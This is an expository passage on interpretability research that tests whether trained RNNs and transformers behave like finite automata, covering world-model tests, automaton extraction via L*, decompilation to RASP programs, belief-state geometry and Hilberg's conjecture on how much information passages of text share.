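Two routes to the same intersection with the same destination lead to the same state, so the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test takes two such routes and samples 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The pair fails if the network gives any turn in those continuations a probability below 1% after the other route. The distinction test takes two routes to different states and continuations that are legal only after the first. It checks whether the network accepts these continuations after the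 first route and rejects them after the second. Vafa and colleagues also made detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression test | True differences found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

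The compression test is strict, since a single rejected turn fails a pair. But a test of only the next turn would not detect the problem, because the network trained on random walks scores 100% on it instead of 50%.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw a map from this network's routes. Their program added new streets only when the real ones could not account for a route. The map still has streets that run in impossible directions and cross above other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors added to a correct map do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

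Training data made a large difference. Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing transformers that had learned the board game Othello. Both passed the usual tests, but the one trained on championship games passed the compression test 0% of the time, and the one trained on synthetic games 98%. When a tenth of the moves were replaced at random, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic one 97%. The networks trained on expert games and shortest routes probably learned less of the automaton because their data leave out many positions that random play or random walks would reach.

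The same problem appeared in general language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them as equivalent in only 21% of cases. The highest rate among the eight models tested was 53%, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

### Explaining the errors too

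When a network fails on longer or unusual strings, the automaton that generated its data is the wrong explanation of the network, even if it describes the task well. The two-state machine agrees with Liu and colleagues' best PARITY networks more than 99% of the time on random 100-symbol strings, but that figure doesn't show which strings the networks get wrong. The explanation that the networks count 1s accounts for their correct answers and also predicts errors when the number of 1s is unusual.

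Reproducing those errors exactly can take far more states than solving the task does. Suppose a network's answer depends only on the length of the string and the number of 1s in it, and its errors follow no simple pattern. Strings of up to 100 symbols have 5,151 possible combinations of length and number of 1s, and an automaton that matches the network may need a separate state for nearly all of them.

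The compression test detects extra states of this kind. If a network treats two routes to the same street corner differently, the automaton that exactly matches the network must have two states where the street map has one. Making the network more accurate could therefore make that automaton smaller.

Delétang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Li and Cotterell judge success by the best of 10 to 20 runs, because they ask whether training can find a solution at all. Other runs with the same data and design often did worse, so an explanation of one successful network cannot be assumed to hold for another trained the same way.

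## How well do automata extracted from trained networks match them?

An explanation that covers a network's mistakes has to start from the network rather than the task. Since the early 1990s, researchers have written programs that take a trained network and construct an automaton meant to produce the same outputs. They began with RNNs because an RNN's memory vector is an obvious place to look for states.

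### Dividing up an RNN's memory

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each number in the memory vector into *q* equal intervals, which cuts the space of possible vectors into boxes. A network with eight numbers and two intervals for each has 2⁸ = 256 boxes. The program starts in the box that contains the network's initial vector, feeds the network each symbol in turn and records which box the new vector falls into. It repeats this from each new box until it finds no more. Every box it reaches becomes a state. A single vector represents all the vectors in the box and determines where the state's arrows lead and whether the state accepts.

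The extracted automaton depends on where the cuts are made. Suppose an RNN tracks PARITY with one number between 0 and 1, which is about 0.1 after an even number of 1s and about 0.9 after an odd number. A cut at 0.5 gives the correct two-state machine. If training had produced 0.55 and 0.9 instead, the same cut would put both values in one interval and produce a one-state machine. Smaller intervals would fix this, but they can split one state into several. Omlin and Giles acknowledge that their algorithm can extract different automata from the same network, and users of such methods generally try several settings and choose the best result by a rule of thumb.

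The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the size of the network. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried the method with two intervals per number on larger RNNs, the smallest of which had 2⁵⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁵. After 1,000 seconds the automata were still incomplete. They often had more than 60,000 states but lacked a path for almost every string of 1,000 symbols. On the strings they did cover, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. But with so many boxes, nearly every vector may have had its own, in which case the automata did little more than record the network's behavior.

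### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that the states found this way can be illusions. Two memory vectors represent the same state only if they pass the Myhill–Nerode test, and even vectors that are very close together can fail it.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and keeps only the fractional part. An observer writes A when the number is in the lowest third, B in the middle third and C in the highest. A can be followed by A or B, B by C or A, and C by B or C. The observer's three-state machine looks random, although the rule is deterministic. Smaller regions only delay the apparent randomness, because each step doubles the distance between nearby numbers. Two numbers that start 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps.

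Kolen found the same behaviour in an RNN with no input and a hidden state of three numbers. A thousand starting vectors, all within 0.01 of a common centre, gave the same outputs until the seventh step. By the fiftieth step, the resulting states had spread over the whole region the network can occupy. An automaton that treated the starting vectors as one state would soon give the wrong output for some of them.

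The choice of regions can change what kind of language a system seems to produce. Kolen imagines a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes *r* if the dot is on the right and *l* if it is on the left. Each wheel produces runs of *r*s followed by runs of *l*s of almost the same length, and slower wheels produce longer runs. Together, the sequences from wheels of every speed form a language that a context-free grammar can describe but no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer adds a third region in the middle, the same wheels produce a language that no context-free grammar can describe.

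This second argument is weaker against a network that answers yes or no, because the network's own output layer sets the boundary between the two answers. An automaton that gives the same answer as the network on every string is correct, however it was found. Kolen's argument still counts against the further claim that the boxes are the network's real states. An RNN with fixed precision always has an exact automaton, but sensitivity to small differences can make that automaton enormous. Kolen adds that a random system with few states is very hard to distinguish from a deterministic one with many.

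Manolios and Fanelli (1994) observed in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* that an RNN trained for long enough can become a true finite automaton, because its dynamics pull nearby vectors together instead of driving them apart. The clusters of vectors in such a network correspond to the automaton's states. Kolen also grants that how well the automaton matches the network may not matter to an engineer who trains the network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network.

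### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, finds states without looking inside the system. In a membership query, the learner asks a teacher whether a particular string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

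The learner records the answers in an observation table. Each row is a prefix, each column is a continuation, and each entry is the teacher's answer for the prefix followed by the continuation. Prefixes with identical rows share a state, so the table applies the Myhill–Nerode test with a finite list of continuations.

Suppose the teacher is a network that has learned PARITY imperfectly. It classifies every string with up to four 1s correctly, but rejects every string with more. The learner starts with one column, for adding nothing, and tests the empty string, 0 and 1. The network rejects the first two and accepts 1. Since 1 gets a different result from the empty string, it becomes a second state. The learner then tests 10, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects. So 10 belongs with 1, and 11 belongs with the empty string. Every arrow now has a destination, and after five tests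 the learner proposes the two-state PARITY machine.

Now comes the equivalence query. The proposed machine accepts 11111 and the network rejects it, so a perfect teacher could return that string. The learner adds a column for each of its endings and asks the new questions:

| Prefix | nothing added | 1 | 11 | 111 | 1111 | 11111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
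| 1 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 111 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| 1111 | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The row for 11 no longer matches the row for the empty string, so 11 becomes a separate state, as do 111 and 1111. Adding another 1 to 1111 gives the same row. The learner proposes a machine with five states, for zero, one, two, three, and four or more 1s. This machine matches the network exactly, including the network's mistakes.

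If the teacher answers every question correctly, L* always finds the smallest exact automaton, in time that grows polynomially with the number of states. Running the network on a string is enough to answer a membership query, but not an equivalence query. Exact equivalence checking can be impractically slow or even impossible, so every extraction program approximates it and loses the guarantee that the automaton matches the network completely.

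Leaving out the equivalence query doesn't work either. If a network accepts only one string of twenty 0s and 1s, its automaton has 22 states, but a learner that can ask only about whole strings may have to try more than a million. In *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, Bhattamishra (2026) proves that learning from membership queries alone is hard in a related setting, and extends L* to a teacher that also reveals which next symbols can still lead to an accepted string. With such a teacher, the learner could find the twenty-symbol string one symbol at a time. A language model's probabilities can supply the same information once someone has set a cut-off.

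The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is a random test. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with learning that only has to be probably and approximately correct under random sampling. An automaton that is wrong about 1% of the strings from some source has only a 5% chance of passing a test on 300 of them. But passing is weak evidence about strings that the source rarely produces. Suppose the network computed PARITY correctly on strings with fewer than eighty 1s and rejected all others. Its exact automaton would have 81 states, but random strings of 100 symbols almost never contain enough 1s to show that two states are too few.

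### A better search for counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues returned to dividing the RNN's memory space into regions, but only to look for counterexamples. Their program compares L*'s proposed automaton with a second one built from those regions. It explores both in parallel, starting with the shortest strings, and checks the network's outputs as it goes. If the network's output for a string differs from the proposed automaton's, that string is a counterexample.

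The program also stops when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposal. Since L* never proposes a larger automaton than it needs, some continuation separates those two states. The program adds this continuation to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network's output differs from the proposal's on either string, the program has found a counterexample. If the outputs match on both, the region was too coarse, and the program splits it. When the exploration ends without conflict, the program accepts the proposal.

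This answers part of Kolen's objection. A bad division into regions can make the search miss something, but it cannot add a false state, because every state in the final automaton is based on strings that the network treats differently. However, as Weiss and colleagues point out, the two automata can match each other without matching the network. In one run, the program accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

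The method worked very well on RNNs that had learned small regular languages. It recovered all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of test cases from 1982, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 RNNs on randomly generated automata, and in 36 cases the method finished with an automaton that accepted exactly the same language as the original. For one group of RNNs, trained on ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on more than 99% of random strings, even those 1,000 symbols long.

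No finite automaton can recognize balanced brackets, so the program could only produce a series of approximations. Each automaton handled brackets nested up to some depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. After 400 seconds the program had reached depth 8, and the result agreed with the networks on 99.98% of their training strings. With random testing in place of the search, L* reached only depth 2 for one network and 3 for the other. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

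Another RNN, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the program found that the network also accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. After three minutes the program produced a machine with 134 states that classified the training strings little better than guessing, and then it ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues report that this happens whenever an RNN has failed to generalise properly. They suspect that the email network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to match.

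### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no memory vector that it updates symbol by symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, therefore train an RNN to imitate the transformer and extract an automaton from the RNN. The RNN learns to reproduce both the transformer's answer and the vector from which the transformer computes it. On one language that the transformer had not learned, copying the vector raised agreement between the automaton and the transformer from 51% to 76%.

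For eight of the sixteen languages, the automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string. These languages included the strings of even length and the strings without three 0s in a row. On three harder languages that the transformers had mostly learned, agreement was between 95% and 99%. On four that they had not learned, such as the binary numbers divisible by 3, agreement was between 69% and 76%.

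In the odd case of PARITY, Zhang and colleagues report that the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, although the transformer was right on only 50%, no better than chance. The RNN from which the automaton was extracted agreed with the transformer on only 50%, so the automaton and the RNN disagreed on about half of all strings. The RNN can therefore hardly account for the automaton's agreement with the transformer. One possible explanation is that the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer. It would then score about 50% on a balanced test, and a one-state automaton would match it almost perfectly.

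For languages that were hard for the transformers, the extracted automata had about 30 states, although fewer than ten are typically enough to recognise these languages. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers memorise particular sequences, and contrast it with the small automata that others have extracted from RNNs. But the email network was an RNN, and its automaton grew to 134 states. Large automata seem to indicate that a network of either kind has not learned the language, but they don't show what it does instead.

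Adriaensen and Maene consider the intermediate RNN unnecessary. They apply Weiss and colleagues' method directly to the transformer's last activations, the vector just before the output layer, and extend L* to Moore machines. For each of seven languages, they trained three small transformers on strings of 32 symbols to name the automaton's current state. The percentages are for the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols:

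| Language | Transformer gives the correct state | Extracted machine agrees with transformer | Runs that returned the exact target machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Begins with 1 | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| Moves on a row of two squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Moves on a row of three squares | 95% | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets that never nest | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
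| Brackets nested at most two deep | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| PARITY | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method recovers the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. Each successful extraction took less than a third of a second.

The two columns of percentages match because, when the extracted machine is the target machine, both measure how often the transformer agrees with the target. The machine for three squares therefore explains none of the errors the transformers make 5% of the time. Even a score of 100% can hide errors. With brackets nested at most two deep, the transformers were always right at the end of the string, but on average they made their first mistake after about 45 symbols.

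PARITY shows how an approximate equivalence query can fail. In two of the three runs, the program returned the two-state PARITY machine within a quarter of a second. The search stops once further symbols lead only to regions it has already visited, so it never reached the lengths at which the transformers fail. In the third run, it found conflicts and kept adding states until it reached its 30-second limit. The large machine it returned was only slightly more accurate than the two-state one, so for PARITY the method found no small machine that matched the network.

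The search is also less reliable for transformers than for RNNs. Unlike an RNN's memory vector, a transformer's last activations do not determine how the network will respond to further input. Two strings can therefore end in the same region, or even at the same vector, and the network can still respond differently when the same text follows each.

### A perfect score for the wrong language

Extraction can nevertheless reveal mistakes that ordinary tests miss. An automaton moves to a "garbage state" and stays there once a string can no longer belong to the language, however it continues. Adriaensen and Maene trained other transformers only on strings in the language, so the training data had no examples that reach this state. The transformers trained on strings of 1s were wrong at all of the final ten positions of the mixed test strings. The extracted machine, which was the target machine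 without its garbage state, matched their output every time.

A common scoring method cannot detect this error. The network predicts which symbols may come next at each position, and a string counts as accepted only if these predictions allow every symbol in it and allow the string to end. Once the network has ruled out one symbol in the string, its later predictions no longer affect the score.

The language of brackets that never nest can be compared with a walker on two squares who steps right on `(` and left on `)`, and stays in place when a step would go past either end. In the string `())()`, the second closing bracket is illegal, and nothing after it can make the string valid. But the walker stays on the left square, where `(` looks legal again. If each square carries the correct list of legal symbols, the walker's machine and the language's own automaton both flag the same closing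 bracket and reject the string. The walker's machine gets a perfect score, although it would be wrong about every string that continues after an illegal symbol. Adriaensen and Maene therefore call such scores misleading as a measure of whether a network has learned a language.

### Programs instead of automata

Automata are poorly suited to describing networks that count or copy. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead extract short programs from small GPT-2-style transformers, each with one to four layers and trained on a single task.

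Their language, D-RASP, belongs to the same family as C-RASP, the counting language used to predict when transformers generalise. Its operations, which correspond to the parts of a transformer, choose which earlier positions to attend to, average information from those positions, transform each position separately and score the possible outputs. A coordinate of a transformer's residual stream usually means nothing by itself, but most D-RASP variables have one entry for each token or each position, so a reader can look up what a number refers to.

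The first step translates the whole network into a program, with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the layers and heads. The program computes exactly what the network does, provided that a fixed rescaling works as well as the usual transformer method of rescaling each vector according to its own spread. The program is of little use to a reader at this stage because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines.

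The second step deletes whatever makes little difference to the answers and, where possible, replaces tables of numbers with simple operations. Both programs shrink to the same three lines, which average the letters in the string, use each letter's share as its score and convert the scores into a prediction. The simple averaging network decides MAJORITY the same way.

One of the extracted programs handles brackets nested at most four deep. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start symbol among the symbols so far, whereas an automaton could use one state per depth. There is always one start symbol, so its share serves as a unit. After the start symbol and `(()`, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The opening share exceeds the closing share by one unit, so the depth is 1. The program allows another opening bracket while the difference is below four units, a closing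 bracket while it is above zero, and the end of the string when it is zero. An automaton would give the same list of legal symbols, but a reader could not learn from it that the network works with averages.

Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of test inputs of up to 150 symbols. They say they chose this threshold by common sense. It is stricter for some tasks than others. If a string has 100 scored positions, all of them must match for the string to count, which allows only about one error per thousand positions if the errors are independent. For tasks with a single answer, such as finding the most frequent letter, the program can differ from the network on one input in ten. The faithful programs matched the network on 95% of inputs on average.

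The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying without repeated symbols, at least one network also worked on inputs of up to 150, and the method found a faithful program for each of these tasks. It failed on the other three (PARITY, binary addition and copying with repetitions). The PARITY network was correct on 94% of strings at the training lengths and 63% at the longest lengths. The networks generalised on 14 of 17 regular languages, and the method found programs for nine of those 14 and none of the other three.

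Whether the method finds a program is strongly but not perfectly linked to how well the network generalises. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on three interleaved MAJORITY problems, and the method found programs for two of the networks, although none of the ten generalised well to the longest inputs. The method also failed on five languages despite good generalisation, including the flip-flop language and the language of strings without three 0s in a row. In all five cases, a fixed rescaling could not replace the network's own rescaling. Several of these languages have very small automata, and for two of them Zhang and colleagues extracted perfectly matching automata from their own transformers. So a network that the method fails to translate into a short program may still have a short finite-state description.

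Erratic behaviour on long strings can explain only some of the method's failures. Huang and colleagues tested six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When the program had to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 symbols, the method succeeded for three networks and still failed for the other three, which apparently reach correct answers in a complicated way. The programs for the first three did not match the networks on longer strings, so they could not explain why the networks fail there.

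Short programs are also not always easy to read. Only about a third of the operations that choose positions, and a fifth of those that transform them, could be replaced with ready-made ones. The rest contain tables or functions that a person has to interpret. In the sorting task, which uses 150 different numbers, one line contains a table with more than 22,000 entries. The table makes sense once someone notices that each number attends to the next larger one. Huang and colleagues used only valid strings as inputs for the regular languages, so Adriaensen and Maene's warning about garbage states applies to these programs too.

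Huang and colleagues doubt that the method would turn a whole language model into a simple program. A language model learns grammar, facts and many tasks from varied text, whereas each of their networks learned one task. They think it more plausible that a large model contains short programs for particular jobs. The program they extracted for copying works like the induction heads that other researchers have found in language models, but nobody has tested whether the method can extract such a program from a language model.

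## Can text be predicted with finitely many states?

The extraction experiments used small networks that had each learned one task. A language model learns to predict ordinary text, and to do that well it has to keep track of whatever in the earlier text helps predict the later text. If this takes an enormous number of states, then every network that predicts text well, whatever its design, has an enormous automaton.

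There are two independent reasons to think that predicting text requires infinitely many states. A predictor cannot see the state of the process that produces a text, so it has to work with probabilities over the possible states, and these can take infinitely many values. Passages of text also seem to share more and more information as they get longer, and a finite set of states can carry only a limited amount from one passage to the next.

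### Inferring a hidden state

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process with finitely many hidden states. At each step it stays in its state or moves to another, and emits a symbol. An observer sees only the symbols. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses an HMM called Mess3, which has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, Mess3 stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

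An observer who knows these numbers can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state and revise all three after every letter. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. If the row vector η is the current belief state, then after the symbol *x* the new one is

η′ = η*T*^(*x*) / (η*T*^(*x*)**1**).

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix *T*^(*x*) is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits *x* and ends up in state *j*. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

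Suppose the observer starts with no information and sees an A. The belief state becomes 0.85 for state 1 and 0.075 for each of the others. Before the next letter, the process may move, which lowers the probability of state 1 to 0.7725 and raises each of the others to 0.11375. If the next letter is also an A, the observer multiplies these numbers by 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, each state's chance of emitting an A. Dividing the results by their sum gives about 0.975, 0.013 and 0.013.

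| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| AAB | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |

After AB, state 2 is the most likely, but after AAB, state 1 is. The observer therefore has to remember more than the last two letters, and no fixed number of letters is enough. As a run of As gets longer, the probability of state 1 rises from 0.850 to 0.975 to 0.988, towards a limit of about 0.989 that it never reaches. Each run length gives a different belief state and a different probability that the next letter is an A. By the Myhill–Nerode argument, a machine that predicts exactly needs a separate state for each run length, so it needs infinitely many states even though the source has only three hidden states.

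This happens because no letter reveals which state Mess3 is in. In Shalizi's example of a source whose 1s come in blocks of even length, a single 0 reveals the state, and two states are enough from then on. Mess3 is therefore one of the probabilistic automata that have no equivalent with only one path per string.

Other three-state sources are easier to predict. Shai and colleagues describe one that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle passes through at most seven belief states and soon knows the position exactly. Different belief states can still give the same prediction for the next symbol. After 01, the next bit is random and the one after it must be 0. After 10, the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is a 1 three times out of four. A predictor that merged these two cases would give the right probabilities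 for the next symbol but not for the one after.

### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings from Mess3. The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of ten letters. That window allows 88,572 different inputs, so they can correspond to only finitely many of the belief states.

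The three probabilities in a belief state add up to 1, so each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points for Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the last layer to the three probabilities. When they plotted the map's outputs, the points formed the same fractal.

A flexible enough fit can find a pattern in almost anything, so the experiment included several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the transformer's design alone did not produce it. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs kept the fractal but broke its connection to the text, and the fitted points then collapsed into the middle of the triangle.

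*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that for the Mess3 source, a linear map can convert next-letter probabilities into belief states and back. The network might therefore represent only these probabilities, which it has to compute anyway to predict the next letter.

In another source, which Shai and colleagues call RRXOR, belief states can be distinguished from next-bit predictions. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between belief states in the trained network closely matched the theoretical distances, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Distances between next-bit predictions gave an R² of only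 0.31. So the network kept track of differences that did not affect the next bit but could affect later ones.

Shai and colleagues could recover these belief states with a linear map only when they gave it the activations of all the layers together. The last layer only has to produce the next prediction, so differences between belief states that affect only later predictions can disappear before that layer.

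The experiments also do not show how the network computes the belief states. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether it contains a circuit for updating probabilities. The formula may describe the result but not the steps, as with the automata for which transformers learn shortcuts. Good prediction also does not require a linear representation, since a transformer with weights set by hand solves RRXOR perfectly without one.

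Balcells and colleagues looked for the same structure in six open language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters from an HMM without further training. A linear map recovered the belief states for all 40 HMMs they tried, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they overwrote the belief state in the activations for the last ten letters, the model's next prediction shifted to fit the new belief state. Inserting a random one had no such effect. It is still unclear whether the part of the belief state that does not affect the next letter influences later predictions.

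The sources in that study were artificial and chosen to be fairly predictable. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to ordinary language. A hidden variable with eight states steered how the training documents were written, and a linear map could recover the belief state from the model trained on them. A control model that had seen the eight states just as often scored only about 0.08 lower in R². Most of the score therefore came from recognising what each state looks like in text, and only a little from learning which state tends to follow which.

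### Several beliefs side by side

For a source with many hidden states, a single list of probabilities is very long. Shai and colleagues expect that for natural language, or even a realistic board game, it would have more entries than the residual stream has dimensions. A network would then have to compress it.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do this when several agents produce the text. Each agent is a small machine with a memory, and each agent's output is the other's input. If two agents have three memory states and three possible actions each, the joint process has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, because one agent's latest action also has to be stored. A joint belief state then takes 26 numbers, since the 27 probabilities must add up to 1. But the paper proves that if the agents start out independent, the observer's beliefs about one remain independent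 of the beliefs about the other, so two separate lists, with 2 and 8 free numbers, contain the same information. As more agents are added, the total length of the separate lists grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the joint list grows exponentially.

A transformer trained on two interacting agents learned the separate lists. A linear map recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the beliefs about only one agent, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the theoretical prediction for the new combination. Such changes did not work well for some other pairs of agents.

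The word "agent" is used loosely here, because Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process of this kind can be treated as two agents in a feedback loop. Splitting the process this way saves space only if the parts are simple. The split can also fail if several of the agents' actions look the same to the observer. Much of what people write makes different actions look the same, because it leaves out most of what happened.

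### Finite descriptions that are not finite-state

The best predictor for Mess3 needs infinitely many states, but you can write it in a few lines with an update formula and three matrices of nine numbers each. Two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.85, are enough to reconstruct all the matrices. Similarly, no finite automaton computes MAJORITY, but a short program with a counter does. An explanation can therefore be finite without being finite-state, and a list of states may be the wrong form for it.

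If small errors are acceptable, a finite list of states works again. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), two texts that lead to nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions, so nearby belief states can share a state in an automaton. For three hidden states, rounding each probability to a multiple of 1% leaves 5,151 possible rounded belief states, and rounding to 0.1% leaves 501,501. The actual number may be lower, because many of these lie in the gaps of the fractal.

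Rounding at every step also adds an error that carries into the next update. These errors do little harm with Mess3, because the source keeps changing state at random and old errors fade along with the old information. They could build up with a source whose old information always stays relevant.

In general, the number of states grows roughly like (1/ε)^(*S*−1), where ε is the tolerance and *S* is the number of hidden states. Ten hidden states give about 4 × 10¹² possible lists at a tolerance of 1%, and about 3 × 10²¹ at 0.1%. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar count for neural networks. A memory of *d* numbers that stays within a ball of radius *K* has at most (2*K*/ε)^*d* distinguishable values. If 2*K*/ε is 100 and *d* is 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Solar Open 2, the upper limit is 10⁸¹⁹², though a network might use only a tiny part of the space.

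The models that Balcells and colleagues tested suggest that far fewer states can be enough for the same average accuracy. Their activations contained detailed belief states, but their predictions were less exact. For most of the HMMs, the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a table based on the last three to five letters. With a three-letter alphabet, a table for five-letter windows has 243 rows. But the table and the model can make different mistakes even when they are equally accurate. The table also would not explain why the activations contained enough information to predict better than the model did.

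### What one passage carries into the next

Mess3 is hard to predict exactly, even though its source has only three hidden states. Shai and colleagues note that an HMM can represent any source of text if it may have infinitely many hidden states. An HMM for balanced brackets, for example, has one hidden state for each nesting depth, and the depth has no limit. The question for ordinary text is whether a finite number of states is enough.

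One test is to measure how much information the text so far gives about the text to come. The mutual information between two passages is the average number of bits that a reader saves when encoding the second by knowing the first. An HMM's past gives information about its future only through its present hidden state, so with *S* hidden states the mutual information is at most log₂ *S* bits, however long the passages are. Mess3 has three hidden states, so its limit is 1.58 bits. A source can therefore have infinitely many belief states even when its past gives very little information about its future. But if the mutual information between passages of text kept growing with their length, no finite number of hidden states would be enough.

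In 1951, Claude Shannon published an experiment in which people guessed the next letter of an English text. Their uncertainty fell as they saw more of the text, up to about 100 letters. In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) recounts that Hilberg saw "a dozen data points lie on a straightish line" and conjectured that the total information in *n* letters grows like the square root of *n*. If so, each further letter would add less information than the last, and the uncertainty about the next letter would fall toward zero. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) reports that researchers generally doubt this and expect some uncertainty to remain for every letter.

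A weaker version of the conjecture avoids the problem. Suppose the information in *n* letters is *hn* + *An*^β, where *h* is the uncertainty that remains for every letter and β is between 0 and 1. The information that two adjacent passages of *n* letters share is the sum of their separate totals minus the total for both together:

2(*hn* + *An*^β) − (2*hn* + *A*(2*n*)^β) = (2 − 2^β)*An*^β.

The terms with *h* cancel, so the shared information grows as a power of *n* whether or not the uncertainty reaches zero. "Hilberg's conjecture" now usually refers to this version.

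| Source | Information that two adjacent passages of *n* symbols share |
|---|---|
| HMM with *S* hidden states | at most log₂ *S* bits at any length |
| Source with a fixed number of unknown parameters | grows with the logarithm of *n* |
| Natural language, if Hilberg's conjecture is true | grows like *n*^β |

*Hilberg Exponents* (2014) contrasts the second and third cases. A coin of unknown bias is an example of the second. A longer record of tosses determines the bias more precisely, so predictions keep improving slightly as the record grows. No finite automaton can make the best possible prediction of the next toss from every record, but a program that counts heads and tosses can.

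The third case needs a source with an endless supply of things to refer back to. Dębowski (2020) constructs one in *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator*, starting from a fixed, endless list of random bits. The source repeatedly outputs a position in the list and the bit at that position. Since some positions come up more often than others, longer passages repeat more and more of the same position-bit pairs. Dębowski thinks human language works in a similar way, as a repetitive description of a reality that may be endlessly complex.

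Dębowski shows that no computable finite-state HMM can be the best model of language if Hilberg's conjecture holds for texts of every length and some computable probability model generates language. Dębowski adds that the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 supports this conclusion. But GPT-3 is also a finite-state process because its context window is limited, so its success is evidence only against much smaller finite-state models.

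### Measurements with language models

Measuring mutual information directly would require the true probability of every passage, which nobody knows, so Chen and colleagues used probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. They scored the second half of each passage with and without the first half as context, and took the difference. They used books published before 1919 and Wikipedia articles, with passages of up to several thousand tokens. As a check, they also made an estimate by pairing second halves with first halves from other passages. Both methods gave a curve close to a power law.

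*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found exponents between about 0.57 and 0.76, depending on the model, the texts and the method. Earlier estimates from compression programs were about 0.95, which Chen and colleagues consider too high because those programs miss much of the regularity in text.

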